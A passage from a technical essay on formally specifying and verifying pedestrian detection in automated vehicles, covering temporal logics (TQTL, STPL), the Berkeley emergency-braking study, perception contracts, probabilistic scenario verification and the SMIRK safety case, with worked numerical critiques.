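| 2 | Car, 0.94 | Other, 0.60 |
| 3 | Car, 0.95 | Bicycle, 0.82 |
| 4 | Car, 0.95 | Not on the list |

Object 4 meets the requirement from every frame. Object 7 has a confidence of 0.85 in frame 0, so it must still be classified as a bicycle in frames 1 and 2, but in frame 2 it isn't. Starting from frame 1, it fails for the same reason. In frame 2 its confidence is 0.60, so frame 2 places no requirement on the frames after it. In frame 3 the confidence is back above 0.8, but the object is missing from frame 4, which is another violation. The formula covers every object in every frame, so one violation makes it false for the whole recording.

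For cases where this is too strict, Hekmatnejad and colleagues suggest a weaker version in which the class has to be right in, say, four frames out of five. Object 7 is classified as a bicycle in only three, so it would fail this version too. The confidence threshold also weakens the formula, because a detector whose confidence never exceeds 0.8 satisfies it however often the classes change.

The result also depends on how the software assigns identifiers. The NTSB found that Uber's software treated Herzberg as a new object whenever her class changed. If it also gave her a new identifier each time, no identifier would ever have changed class. The formula would still have been violated, provided the confidence was high enough, because the old identifier would have disappeared.

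Another way to follow an object is by its position. Perception software usually draws a bounding box, a rectangle that encloses the object in the image. TQTL cannot compare these boxes, so Hekmatnejad and colleagues combined it with a logic of space to create Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL). A formula in STPL can take the intersection of two boxes, even from different frames, and compute its area. The condition

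Area(box(i) ∩ box(j)) ≥ 0.3 × Area(box(i))

holds if at least 30% of box i lies inside box j. This can rule out an object that "teleports" across the image between frames. STPL can also use three-dimensional boxes, for example to require each one to contain at least one lidar point.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues propose replacing "the same identifier" with "overlapping boxes of the same class" when the identifiers are unreliable. For the Tempe crash, an engineer would have to drop "of the same class", because otherwise the formula would not compare a box classed as "vehicle" with the "bicycle" box that replaced it.

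All these formulas need a list of objects. Embedding Temporal Logic, proposed in 2026, refers to a network's internal representations instead.

### Tests on recordings and in simulation

Hekmatnejad and colleagues wrote 15 example requirements and tried most of them on six camera frames from KITTI, a widely used collection of driving recordings. The frames span a fifth of a second. The detector was SqueezeDet, a neural network from 2017 that had to distinguish cars, cyclists and pedestrians. One object went from cyclist to pedestrian and back twice:

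| Frame | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Cyclist | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
| Confidence | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

This violates the requirement that an object keep its class. The first change looks like a real change of class, because 87% of the box in frame 2 lies inside the box from frame 1. But none of the confidences is above 0.8, so the formula in the invented example would not have applied to any of the changes.

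The recording also violates a requirement that every new object appear in the next two frames. A pedestrian with identifier 4 in frame 0 is missing from frame 1. But the published coordinates show a pedestrian with identifier 3 in almost the same place in frame 1, and about 81% of the new box is inside the old one. The detector had found the same pedestrian again, but the identifier had changed. Hekmatnejad and colleagues assigned the identifiers by hand and acknowledge that these don't follow every object correctly. A violation therefore shows that the output is inconsistent, but somebody has to look at the frames to find out what went wrong.

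In a separate test on KITTI, they treated the dataset's own labels as detector output, and their tool found mismatches too. Data that engineers use as ground truth can therefore fail a consistency check.

STPL's tool checks recordings after the drive. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, had already built a monitor that checks each frame as it arrives, using TQTL and an earlier spatial extension of it. They connected it to CARLA, a driving simulator, with the YOLO detector and a tracking program called SORT. In one scene a cyclist crossed a poorly lit road after sunset, and in the other a partly hidden pedestrian suddenly stepped into the road. The monitor checked two requirements:

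- If an object has a confidence above 0.8 and isn't near the edge of the image, it must also have been in the previous frame, with a confidence above 0.7.
- At least 30% of an object's box must overlap its box in the previous frame.

The condition about the edges prevents false alarms when an object leaves the camera's view. But the first requirement could still give a false alarm for someone who steps out from behind a van in the middle of the image, if the detector's first report of them has a confidence above 0.8.

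The printed formula for the second requirement has a different problem. It requires the previous frame to contain some object such that, if it has the same identifier, the boxes overlap. Any object with a different identifier meets this condition automatically, because the "if" part is false. If two people are in view, the formula can therefore be true even when one person's box jumps across the image, which the requirement is meant to rule out. Replacing "some object" with "every object" fixes this.

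Balakrishnan and colleagues reported how long the checks took, but not how many violations they found:

| Average number of objects | First requirement | Second requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.007 ms | 0.007 ms |
| 5 | 0.014 ms | 0.023 ms |
| 10 | 0.54 ms | 0.63 ms |

A camera that takes 25 frames a second leaves 40 ms to check each frame, so these checks would easily have kept up. But going from five objects to ten multiplied the time by 39 for the first requirement and by 27 for the second, and a busy crossing can have far more than ten objects. The time grows exponentially with the number of objects that a formula compares at once. Checking STPL formulas is intractable in the worst case, although Hekmatnejad and colleagues identify a large family of formulas that a program can check in polynomial time.

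The experiments show that such requirements can be checked and that detectors of that period could violate them within a fraction of a second. They don't show how often current detectors violate them, or whether an alarm would come early enough to prevent a collision.

### Alarms, delays and consistent errors

A monitor that runs in the car needs a response to each violation. In Tempe the class had already changed 5.2 seconds before the impact, which would have left plenty of time to slow down. But a car that slowed at every change of class would have slowed several times in the fifth of a second from KITTI. Uber had introduced its one-second wait to avoid reacting to false alarms, and a monitor with strict requirements would bring those false alarms back.

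Looser requirements cause fewer false alarms but delay real ones. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) stress that the car keeps moving while an error goes undetected. Their example is a perception system that runs at ten frames a second. At that rate, collecting five frames to apply a four-out-of-five rule takes about half a second, during which a car going 45 mph travels 10 m.

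Consistency is also only indirect evidence that perception is right, as Cheng and colleagues point out. If Uber's software had classified Herzberg as "other" with high confidence in every frame, it would have satisfied the formula. But it would also have treated her as stationary throughout, and would not have treated her as an obstacle until she was directly in the car's path.

A detector that never reported her would also satisfy the formula, because "every object in this frame" covers only the objects the detector reports. To catch that error, the monitor would need a second sensor that did detect her, or engineers would need a recording in which someone had marked her position.

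## The Berkeley emergency-braking study and system-level specification

A detector that never reports a pedestrian can pass a consistency check, but a car that relies on it will hit pedestrians. Engineers could instead require that the car not hit a pedestrian, without mentioning the detector in the requirement. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017; first version 2016) argues for this approach.

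They accept that a formal specification of a learned component is hard to write, and perhaps impossible if the task amounts to imitating a human. But they think engineers may not need one, and can instead specify the whole car, or the smallest part of it that contains the detector and has a precise purpose. Their example is a car that keeps a minimum distance from every object while it moves, which they say "should be straightforward to specify". This system-level specification refers to positions and movement, so engineers don't have to define a pedestrian in pixels.

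The argument depends on the detector being a means to an end. Uber's software classed Elaine Herzberg as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", but with any label, including "pedestrian", her safety depended on whether the car braked in time. *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar point about lanes, which are hard to define by pixel brightness even though "stay in the lane" is a clear requirement. The paper adds that the car as a whole can tolerate an occasional misclassification, because the next images may correct it before the car has moved far.

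A system-level specification is less useful to an engineer who has to test the detector on its own. For this purpose, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry suggest specification mining, which infers a likely specification from recorded behaviour. They also suggest quantitative specifications, because engineers train networks to reduce a loss function, while under most formal specifications a run can only pass or fail.

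### The braking loop and its two imaginary classifiers

Dreossi, Seshia and colleagues applied the approach to an automatic emergency brake that works in a loop. A camera takes a picture of the road, and a neural network classifies whether it shows an obstacle. The controller uses this result, the car's speed and the distance to the obstacle to determine whether to brake. The car then moves, and the camera takes its next picture from the new position.

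Their first case study simulated a car approaching a stationary one. Radar measured the distance up to 30 m, and beyond that the system relied on the camera alone. The controller estimated the time to a collision and switched between four modes. In safe mode it did nothing, and in warning mode it left the braking to the driver. If the driver didn't react, braking mode slowed the car. Once the controller calculated that a crash was unavoidable, collision mitigation mode applied the brakes fully.

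The specification was G (distance > 0), which means the car never reaches the obstacle. The car could start at up to 40 mph and up to 60 m away, and the camera could deliver any 1000-by-600-pixel picture. Simulations can cover the speeds and distances, which are only two numbers, but not all the pictures. Dreossi and colleagues therefore left out the pictures at first, replacing the real classifier with one that is always right and then with one that is always wrong. For each, they mapped the starting speeds and distances from which the car avoids a collision.

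| With a perfect classifier | With an always-wrong classifier | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| No collision | No collision | The brake copes without the classifier |
| No collision | Collision | The classifier's answers may decide the outcome |
| Collision | Collision | Better vision would not help |

The middle row is the region of uncertainty, which contains every start that is safe with the perfect classifier but not with the always-wrong one. In this system the region lies beyond 30 m, because the brake doesn't use the classifier at shorter distances.

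The maps come from a finite number of simulations, so their borders are approximate. The method also assumes that no classifier does more harm than one that is always wrong. This is plausible for a brake that reacts to one classification at a time, but in Uber's software, changes in classification were themselves harmful.

### From missed cars to collisions

Dreossi and colleagues then looked for pictures from this region that a real classifier gets wrong. They inserted a car into a picture of a desert road and varied the car's left-to-right position, its distance and the brightness of the picture, each on a scale from 0 to 1. This let them describe each picture with three numbers instead of 1.8 million pixel values. They chose 1,000 combinations with a method that spreads points more evenly than random sampling, and ran two well-known image classifiers, AlexNet and Inception-v3, on the resulting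 pictures.

They used the answers to build a simpler function that predicts where each classifier fails. On 300 other pictures, the function's output differed from AlexNet's 8.7% of the time and from Inception-v3's 17.3% of the time. It showed that AlexNet tended to recognise a car in either lane but miss one in the middle of the road.

A missed car doesn't always lead to a collision, so the last step was to run the full simulation with a misclassified picture. The score in this table is the robustness value, which here equals the shortest distance in the run:

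| Starting speed and distance | Obstacle's place on the road | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph, 40 m | Middle | −24.60 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | Middle | −23.86 |
| 27 mph, 45 m | Right | +9.09 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | Middle | −24.38 |
| 31 mph, 56 m | Left | +12.41 |

A score of −24.60 means the car went 24.6 m past the obstacle, presumably because the simulation doesn't stop at contact. When the researchers moved the obstacle to a place where AlexNet recognised it, the car stopped in time from the same speed and distance. The missed detection therefore caused the collision in both pairs.

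Other missed detections were harmless. For example, the car scored +9.93 when it started from 28 mph and 50 m, although the classifier had failed. Inception-v3 missed a car at 4.88 m, but this did not matter because braking depended on radar by then.

The controller probably contributed to the collisions. A car travelling at 25 mph can stop within the radar's 30 m range by decelerating at about 2.1 m/s², which is gentle braking. The simulated car had that distance and exact radar readings, and still hit the obstacle. A better controller might have shrunk the region of uncertainty without any change to the classifier. Testing the classifier alone could not have revealed this.

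In the second case study, Dreossi and colleagues modified Udacity's driving simulator so that the car followed a fixed route and braked when a small network detected a cow. They trained the network on 80% of a set of 1,000 images, and it classified 95% of the rest correctly. They then moved the cow up to 4 m to either side, turned it and changed the amount of red in the picture. This exposed a cluster of misclassified images and at least one isolated failure. They report that most of the misclassified images led to a collision in simulation, but don't give a count. They ran the search directly on the complete system, without the two imaginary classifiers, so only the first study tested the full method.

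Neither study included a pedestrian. The specification can stay the same, since it only involves distance, but the search would need new pictures. Three numbers can't describe all the ways people bend, turn, carry things and walk behind parked cars.

The formula in the cow study requires the distance between the car's position and the cow's position to stay above zero. If each position is a point in the middle of the body, the bumper hits the cow while the two points are still a couple of metres apart, so the formula would be satisfied in most collisions. A minimum distance Δ avoids this problem if Δ is large enough or the distance is measured from surface to surface.

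### Four scenes for the minimum-distance formula

The emergency-brake formula from Seshia and colleagues, which the parked car satisfied, includes such a minimum:

G [car moving ⇒ distance to object > Δ]

With the same values as before (2 m for Δ, and more than 0.1 m/s for "moving") and distances measured from surface to surface, four invented scenes get these results:

| Scene | Score | Result |
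|---|---|---|
| A car passes 1 m from a woman on the kerb at 30 km/h | −1 | Violated |
| A man walks into a car that has been standing still | +0.1 | Satisfied |
| A truck pushes a waiting car forward at 1 m/s, to within 1.5 m of a man on a crossing | −0.5 | Violated |
| A child steps out 8 m ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, which brakes at 7 m/s² and hits her at 32 km/h | −2 | Violated |

The formula's result for the woman on the kerb is wrong, because cars on narrow streets routinely pass people at this distance. Since the formula covers every object, a row of parked cars 1 m from the lane would also make the street impassable. Reducing Δ to 0.5 m would fix both problems, but it would let a car pass 60 cm from a child at 60 km/h. Engineers could make Δ grow with speed, but parked cars would then block the street again unless the larger Δ applied only to people. That restriction would bring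 back the word "pedestrian", which the formula was meant to avoid.

Another fix is to count only objects in the car's path, but the woman may step into it, so the specification would have to include assumptions about how she might move. Uber's software predicted Herzberg's movement and placed her outside the car's path until it was too late.

The formula gives the right result when a man walks into a stopped car, but it gives the same result when a car cuts in front of a runner and stops 2.1 m away from him. If he is running at 4 m/s, he has about half a second to avoid it. To exclude this case, the formula would have to require the car to stop early enough for people to react, and someone would have to decide how much time they need. The formula also forbids a stopped car from setting off while anyone stands within 2 m, including people waiting on the pavement.

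If another vehicle hits the car from behind and pushes it towards a man on a crossing, the car violates the formula. The violation correctly reflects the danger to the man, but it wrongly faults the car's software if the car had stopped properly and kept its brakes on. Engineers could count only movement that the car's own motor causes, but then a car could coast into someone without violating the formula. They could also exclude rear-end impacts from the environment model, E, but a proof would then cover nothing that happens after such an impact, even if the car had caused it by braking hard for a plastic bag.

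If a child steps out from behind a parked van 8 m ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, no software could meet the requirement, because the car needs almost 14 m to stop when braking at 7 m/s², even if it reacts instantly. The environment assumptions, E, would have to exclude people who step out inside the stopping distance, including this child. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry want cars to monitor such assumptions as they drive, but a car can't check that nobody is standing behind a parked van.

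The alternative is to drive more slowly. With a reaction time of half a second, a car that must stop 2 m short of someone who appears 8 m ahead can go no faster than about 23 km/h. If people may appear 3 m ahead, the limit falls to about 6 km/h, a brisk walking pace. Rules that assign blame, such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, avoid this choice because they require only that the car behave properly.

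The scores can also rank violations in the wrong order. A car that creeps into someone at 0.5 m/s scores −0.4, because "not moving" fails by only 0.4 and the formula takes the larger of its two scores. The harmless pass at the kerb scores −1, so a tool that searches for the lowest score would rank it as the worse violation. This happens because the formula compares metres per second with metres, and an engineer would have to rescale one of them.

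The system-level approach still lets people discuss all four scenes in terms of distance, speed and time, and disagree about exact numbers, which nobody can do with a definition of a pedestrian in pixels. But the minimum-distance property is less straightforward than Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry suggested.

### Why the region of uncertainty does not specify the detector

An engineer who builds the detector still needs to know how good it has to be. The region of uncertainty shows where mistakes may matter, but Seshia and colleagues concede in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that such constraints only guide the search for counterexamples and are not a specification for the network.

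In the first case study, the region shows that a missed car at 25 mph and 40 m deserves attention, but not how late the detector may notice the car or how many pictures in a row it may get wrong. Requiring the classifier to be right on every picture in any run that starts in the region would be enough to prevent the collisions, but it would also forbid harmless misses and need a definition of all the pictures that show a car.

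Engineers usually use an assume-guarantee specification to divide a proof between components. One component guarantees something about its output, and the proof for the rest of the system assumes that guarantee. For a detector, a useful guarantee would state which errors the rest of the car can tolerate.

### Perception contracts

Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues define a guarantee of this kind in *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems* (2023). They start with a controller that is safe when perception is perfect. They show that it is safe using an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, rules out every unsafe state and stays true after each step. A perception contract is a set of pairs, each with a true value and an estimate. A pair may belong to the contract only if the invariant stays true when the controller acts on the estimate.

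In an invented example, a car is travelling at 50 km/h towards a pedestrian, and its controller brakes fully at 7 m/s² when the estimated distance is 20 m or less. The car updates its estimate every tenth of a second and travels 1.4 m in that time. Stopping takes 13.8 m, and the invariant is that the car can still stop before reaching the pedestrian.

If the pedestrian is more than about 15.2 m away, any estimate of her distance keeps the invariant true, because the car has room to wait for the next estimate. If she is closer than that, the car can't safely go another step without braking, so the estimate must be 20 m or less. For example, if she is 15 m away, an estimate of 19 m is acceptable but one of 21 m is not.

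This requirement on the detector comes from what the car needs in order to stop. It allows any error when the pedestrian is far away. When she is close, it rules out only estimates above 20 m, which would delay braking. But it also allows a detector that always reports someone 1 m ahead, because a car that brakes all the time meets the invariant. As with the parked car, engineers would have to add a requirement that the car make progress.

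Astorga and colleagues prove that the whole system is safe under three assumptions:

- The invariant proves safety with perfect perception and a model of the environment.
- Everything the real environment can do is possible in the model.
- Perception stays within the contract in every state that the system can reach.

Logic solvers can help check that a proposed contract preserves the invariant. Nobody can prove that perception satisfies the contract, because there is no formal description of which images belong to which true state. Astorga and colleagues instead suggest testing perception extensively in places where extra sensors measure the true state. The contract turns "find all pedestrians" into an exact question about distances, but the answer still depends on which images are tested.

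The researchers tried the method on a simulated electric vehicle that follows a lane at about 10 km/h, and on a robot that drives between rows of corn. For the lane-following vehicle, they collected 24,144 simulated images from roads with two, four or six lanes, in daylight and at dawn. They divided the vehicle's possible positions and headings into 40 regions and used a program to learn a contract for each. Each contract had to preserve the invariant and include all the safe estimates the network had made in that region.

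The original invariant required the vehicle to get closer to the middle of the lane at every step. Near the middle, even a tiny error could violate it, so the researchers relaxed it there. With this change and speeds from 2.5 to 3.0 m/s, the program found contracts for all 40 regions in its more detailed version. But in ten regions, even some training images led to unsafe actions. When the vehicle was near the edge and pointing away from the middle, perception often failed and the controller steered it off the road. A contract for such a region describes which estimates would be safe, but the network doesn't always produce them.

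The researchers then recorded 800 new simulated drives. With the relaxed invariant, the contracts correctly distinguished safe from unsafe estimates about 99.9% of the time in the safe regions and, depending on the version, 80% or 89% of the time in the unsafe regions. When the main solver returned only false counterexamples, the researchers accepted the contract, though they acknowledge that they had not strictly proved it safe.

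Hsieh and colleagues had used a simpler method in 2022. They took the network's typical estimate for each region and computed the largest set of estimates around it that kept the vehicle safe. In parts of the state space, more than 90% of the network's real outputs fell within these sets, but the match could be poor when the vehicle was in the middle of the lane, where it was safest. They write that formally linking such a set to the real network is well beyond existing techniques.

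A contract refers to the true state, so a car on an ordinary road can't check it directly. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) therefore invert the contract. Their software infers from each estimate the set of true states that could have produced it, and the controller acts on the most dangerous one. For example, if an estimate of 20 m could come from any true distance between 12 and 22 m, the car behaves as if the distance were 12 m.

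Miao and colleagues tested this correction on simulated cruise control, with one vehicle following another in several kinds of weather. It kept the system safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios where the original had become unsafe. The vehicle took 2.8% longer on average in the corrected scenarios. They attribute the remaining 12 failures to inferred sets that didn't always include the true state. They had learned these sets from data, so the safety argument failed where the data did not represent the conditions the car encountered.

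In related work on aircraft, *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) applies contracts to camera-based automatic landing. Li, Ji and colleagues use a more general kind of contract to find the conditions in which such a landing system remains stable. Their method could help engineers derive an operational design domain (ODD) instead of choosing it in advance.

### Probabilities for each kind of environment

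If perception violates its contract once in a thousand estimates, the safety proof no longer applies, and the contract gives no probability of an accident. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, calculate such a probability. They divide operation into scenarios, each with one kind of environment and a fixed number of time steps. For each environment and true state, they count how often the network gives each estimate. They combine these frequencies with the controller and the vehicle's movement in a Markov chain, a model in which the current state alone determines the probabilities of the next one. A program can then calculate the probability that the system reaches an error state.

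One of their case studies is TaxiNet, a Boeing network that helps an experimental system to keep an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. An error means that the aircraft is more than 8 m off the line or points more than 35 degrees away from it. TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly for 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. The table gives the worst-case probability of an error over two periods of 20 steps, for an aircraft that has at least a 90% chance of starting close to the centre line and roughly aligned with it:

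| Lighting | Probability of an error |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% |

The pooled figure would be far too pessimistic for a sunny day and far too optimistic at night. This is a reason to calculate separate daylight and darkness figures for a pedestrian detector.

The other case study uses a simulated model race car with lidar. From a similarly favourable start, the worst-case probability of an error was 6.9% for four right turns and 33.8% for four left turns. The researchers assumed that the controller always had correct information about which kind of track section the car was on.

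Watson and colleagues also derive a limit for journeys whose scenarios are unknown in advance. Suppose that a condition on the starting state keeps the probability of an error in any one scenario at or below ε, and that this condition still holds after each scenario without an error. Then the probability of an error in k scenarios is at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k

For TaxiNet in bright light, they proved this with ε at 1%, which gives a limit of 63% after 100 periods. For any mixture of bright and dark periods, they used an ε of 30.6%, which gives a limit of 97% after ten periods. The true probability may be lower, but a limit this high is of little use. Watson and colleagues advise taking their error probabilities "with a grain of salt", because the models are highly simplified.

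Their calculation also assumes that the chance of each estimate depends only on the environment and the current state, not on what the network reported a moment earlier. This assumption could be badly wrong for pedestrians. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of images and each miss is independent, the probability that it misses them five times in a row is one in 100,000. But if it misses the same tenth of people in every image, perhaps because they are wearing dark coats, the probability is one in ten.

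## SMIRK and the step from a braking requirement to detector requirements

Engineers who train a pedestrian detector need targets for it, such as how many pedestrians it may miss and how often it may raise a false alarm. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) derives such targets from a requirement on a complete braking system. The system, SMIRK, runs only in a driving simulator. Its code, images and safety argument are public, so outsiders can check each step.

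SMIRK assists a human driver and can only brake. A radar tracks objects ahead, and the software calculates the time to a collision, assuming the car and the object keep their speed and direction. If less than four seconds remain, a YOLO network checks the latest camera image for a pedestrian. An anomaly detector then compares the detection with the training images, and a few simple rules reject impossible detections, such as flying pedestrians. If the detection passes every check, SMIRK brakes as hard as it can.

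### The braking requirement

The top-level requirement is that SMIRK must start emergency braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This rules out both missing pedestrians and braking for anything else, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. A detector that always reports someone 1 m ahead can satisfy a perception contract, but it violates this requirement. A car that brakes and still hits someone meets the requirement, because it doesn't require the car to avoid contact.

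The operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on single-lane asphalt roads through open green fields, in clear daylight with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The Tempe crash would have been outside this domain, if only because it happened at night.

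Borg and colleagues split the braking requirement into two requirements on the recognition software. It must identify pedestrians "in all valid scenarios" once the radar gives a time to collision below four seconds, and it must reject false detections that don't resemble the training data. The four-second threshold comes from an earlier pedestrian-braking system, and the team checked it against braking distances at different speeds. But no trained network identifies every pedestrian in all valid scenarios, so the team also had to specify how much error to allow.

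### Six numbers for the detector

The limits apply to objects that the radar has reported as less than four seconds away. Most of these limits are adapted from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings*, a 2020 paper by Gauerhof and colleagues.

| Requirement | Limit | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found, within 80 m | At least 93% | An example in published safety guidance, which trials with SMIRK supported |
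| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | At most 7% | Earlier work by members of the team |
| False finds, within 80 m | At most 0.1 per 100 images | The same earlier work |
| Runs of five images, within 80 m | No more than one miss in 99% of runs | Adapted from Gauerhof and colleagues |
| Position error, within 80 m | At most 50 cm | Adapted from Gauerhof and colleagues |
| Speed of inference | At least 10 images a second | Faster processing would hardly shorten the stopping distance |

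Only the last reason refers to stopping distance. The 80 m range fits the four-second threshold, because a car at 70 km/h covers 78 m in that time. But the paper doesn't connect the 93% requirement to the car's brakes, and the 7% limit is mostly the same requirement in reverse.

### Working back from the stopping distance

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h, needs 0.5 s to get from a correct detection to full braking, and then slows at 7 m/s². It covers 6.9 m during the delay and 13.8 m while braking, or about 21 m in total. At ten images a second, it travels 1.4 m between images, or about 4 m over three images. If the detector may miss the pedestrian in three images in a row, she therefore has to be in view from 25 m. If she comes into view at 21 m and the detector misses her in three images, the car hits her at about 27 km/h.

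The number of misses the car can afford therefore depends on where people come into view. The last column of this table assumes a 7% chance of a miss in each image, independent of the other images:

| Pedestrian comes into view at | Images before the car must start to react | Chance of missing her in all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 22 m | 1 | 7% |
| 25 m | 4 | 24 in a million |
| 27 m | 5 | 1.7 in a million |
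| 56 m (four seconds away) | 26 | 1 in 10³⁰ |

A 93% detection rate is poor when a pedestrian appears at 22 m, because the car gets only one chance to detect them. If the pedestrian appears at 56 m, a detector that missed the pedestrian in half of all images would still be good enough, provided the misses were independent. The required detection rate therefore depends on how suddenly pedestrians may appear, which an engineer would have to specify before deriving it.

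The other two limits are easier to relate to braking. If the car overestimated the distance by 50 cm and had no margin, it would brake 0.04 s late and reach the pedestrian at nearly 10 km/h. This error matters less in SMIRK, which gets the time to collision from the radar. Doubling the inference speed to 20 images a second would save at most 0.7 m of travel.

### Results in the simulator

Borg and colleagues generated their images with eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue and five simple shapes, such as cones and cubes. They trained the network on three of the figures. Engineers from another company in the project, who had not worked on the network, ran the final tests on 208,884 images of three other figures (a businesswoman, a child and a male road worker) and two shapes.

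| Requirement | Limit as written | Network alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False finds, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detection rates look low compared with the miss rates because the researchers divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. The full system detected pedestrians in 98% of the images that contained them. The largest position error was 12.8 cm, and the slowest image in the driving tests took 52 ms to process, about half the time allowed.

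Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. But their results table allows two or more misses in 3% of runs, whereas the written requirement allows them in only 1%. Under the written limits, the network alone produces too many false detections, and the system with the anomaly detector has too many runs with two or more misses.

The full system did much worse than average on some groups. It missed the child in 24% of the images beyond 80 m, where the child covers only a few pixels. Borg and colleagues treat this distance as outside the ODD, show that detection of the child meets the limits within 80 m, and record the weakness in a log of known errors. They also log the system's weakness with people partly outside the picture, whom it missed in 22% of images. That is three times the 7% limit, which applies only to the average over everyone within 50 m. A requirement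 that the detector perform "in all situations" within the ODD seems to call for more than a good average.

They also drove the complete system through 25 encounters with pedestrians. SMIRK started braking at the first possible image every time and avoided 23 collisions. In one of the two collisions, it slowed from 40 to 11 km/h before hitting a woman who had started 15 m away. In the other, a woman ran towards the car from 20 m ahead, and the car slowed only from 16.00 to 15.99 m/s. The car would have reached her after about a second, so the brakes had time to slow it more, and the paper doesn't explain why they didn't. Both runs passed because the test was whether SMIRK started to brake.

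The 25 encounters represent 2,430 combinations of appearance, direction, speed and position. They were meant to include every pair of values at least once, but 25 encounters are too few, because six appearances and five directions alone make 30 pairs. Only one encounter had a pedestrian moving straight towards the car, and it was also the only one in which the brakes had almost no effect.

### Runs of missed images

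The 1.7 in a million chance of five misses in a row again depends on the misses being independent. But images a tenth of a second apart are almost identical, so whatever made the network miss the pedestrian in the first image is probably still there in the second.

SMIRK's results show roughly how large this effect is. Within 80 m, the network alone missed 0.14% of pedestrian images. If these misses were independent, about 0.002% of five-image runs would contain two or more misses. The measured rate was 0.13%, about 70 times as high. With the anomaly detector added, the rate would be 0.37% if misses were independent, but the measured rate was 2.3%.

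The network missed pedestrians within 50 m in 165 images, and it also missed pedestrians at the edge of the picture in 165 images. These are probably the same images. If so, the 0.18% miss rate within 50 m combines a 16% rate for people at the edge with a rate of zero for everyone else.

The anomaly detector raised the number of missed images from 74 to 87 for the businesswoman, but from 54 to 2,600 for the road worker. The network had recognised him in nearly every image, but the anomaly detector then rejected many of these correct detections, perhaps because nobody in the training images wore work clothes. Borg and colleagues discuss the child's results but not the road worker's. Once SMIRK has rejected an object as an anomaly, it keeps rejecting it, so one wrong rejection can prevent braking for the rest of the approach.

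The requirement on runs of five images limits such concentrations but does not rule them out. A detector that always finds 99 people out of 100 and never finds the hundredth would meet all three limits on misses, even though the car would never brake for the hundredth person. Its detection rate is 99%, and 99% of its runs contain no misses.

A better requirement would count encounters instead of images. It could limit the share of encounters in which the car comes within stopping distance of the pedestrian before the detector finds them. Testing this would require many different people, but the 208,884 images in SMIRK's final tests show only three people.

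### False braking as a hazard

A detector's false alarms may seem to be a matter of comfort, but the hazard analysis for SMIRK lists them next to missed pedestrians. Hazard analyses of this kind rate how severe the harm could be and how well people could still prevent it:

| Hazard | Severity | Can the driver prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | Very high | Usually, by braking |
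| Ghost braking | High, possibly fatal | Hardly at all |

Ghost braking can harm people in the car behind, who may have no time to stop. Without a limit on ghost braking, engineers could meet every requirement on missed pedestrians by lowering the confidence threshold at which the network reports a pedestrian. Borg and colleagues set this threshold at 0.448 to satisfy the limit on false detections in their development images, and this determined the miss rate.

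The limit of 0.1 false finds per 100 images is less strict than it seems. At ten images a second, the network processes 40 images in four seconds. If false finds were independent and a single one could trigger the brakes, a cone in the car's path would cause ghost braking about 4% of the time. False finds also include pedestrians whom the network found but enclosed in a box of the wrong size. Braking for them would be correct, so the rate of false finds doesn't directly measure ghost braking.

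The anomaly detector brought SMIRK under the limit. It compresses and then rebuilds the part of the image that contains the detection. It learned to do this on the training images, so it rebuilds unfamiliar objects less accurately, and SMIRK rejects a detection if the error is too large. In the final tests, this removed 307 false detections within 80 m, including all those of simple shapes, but added 2,762 misses. Within 10 m, the anomaly detector couldn't reliably tell cylinders from people, so the team switched it off at that range.

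This trade-off may be acceptable with a driver who can brake for the people SMIRK misses. In Tempe, Uber relied on its safety driver in a similar way, but she was looking down. In a car without a driver, nobody could brake for a pedestrian SMIRK missed, and engineers would have to rate both hazards again.

### The safety case as an argument

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a claim and divides it into smaller claims until a reader can inspect the evidence for each one, such as a test report. Borg and colleagues followed AMLAS, a six-stage method from the University of York that requires 34 documents.

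The main claim about SMIRK is that its recognition software meets its safety requirements within the ODD. This depends on claims that the requirements are appropriate, that the images are sufficient, that the team trained the network properly, that independent tests confirm the network meets the requirements, and that all this still holds once the network is part of the car. The evidence that the requirements are appropriate is a formal review in which engineers from the partner organisations read them and listed problems.

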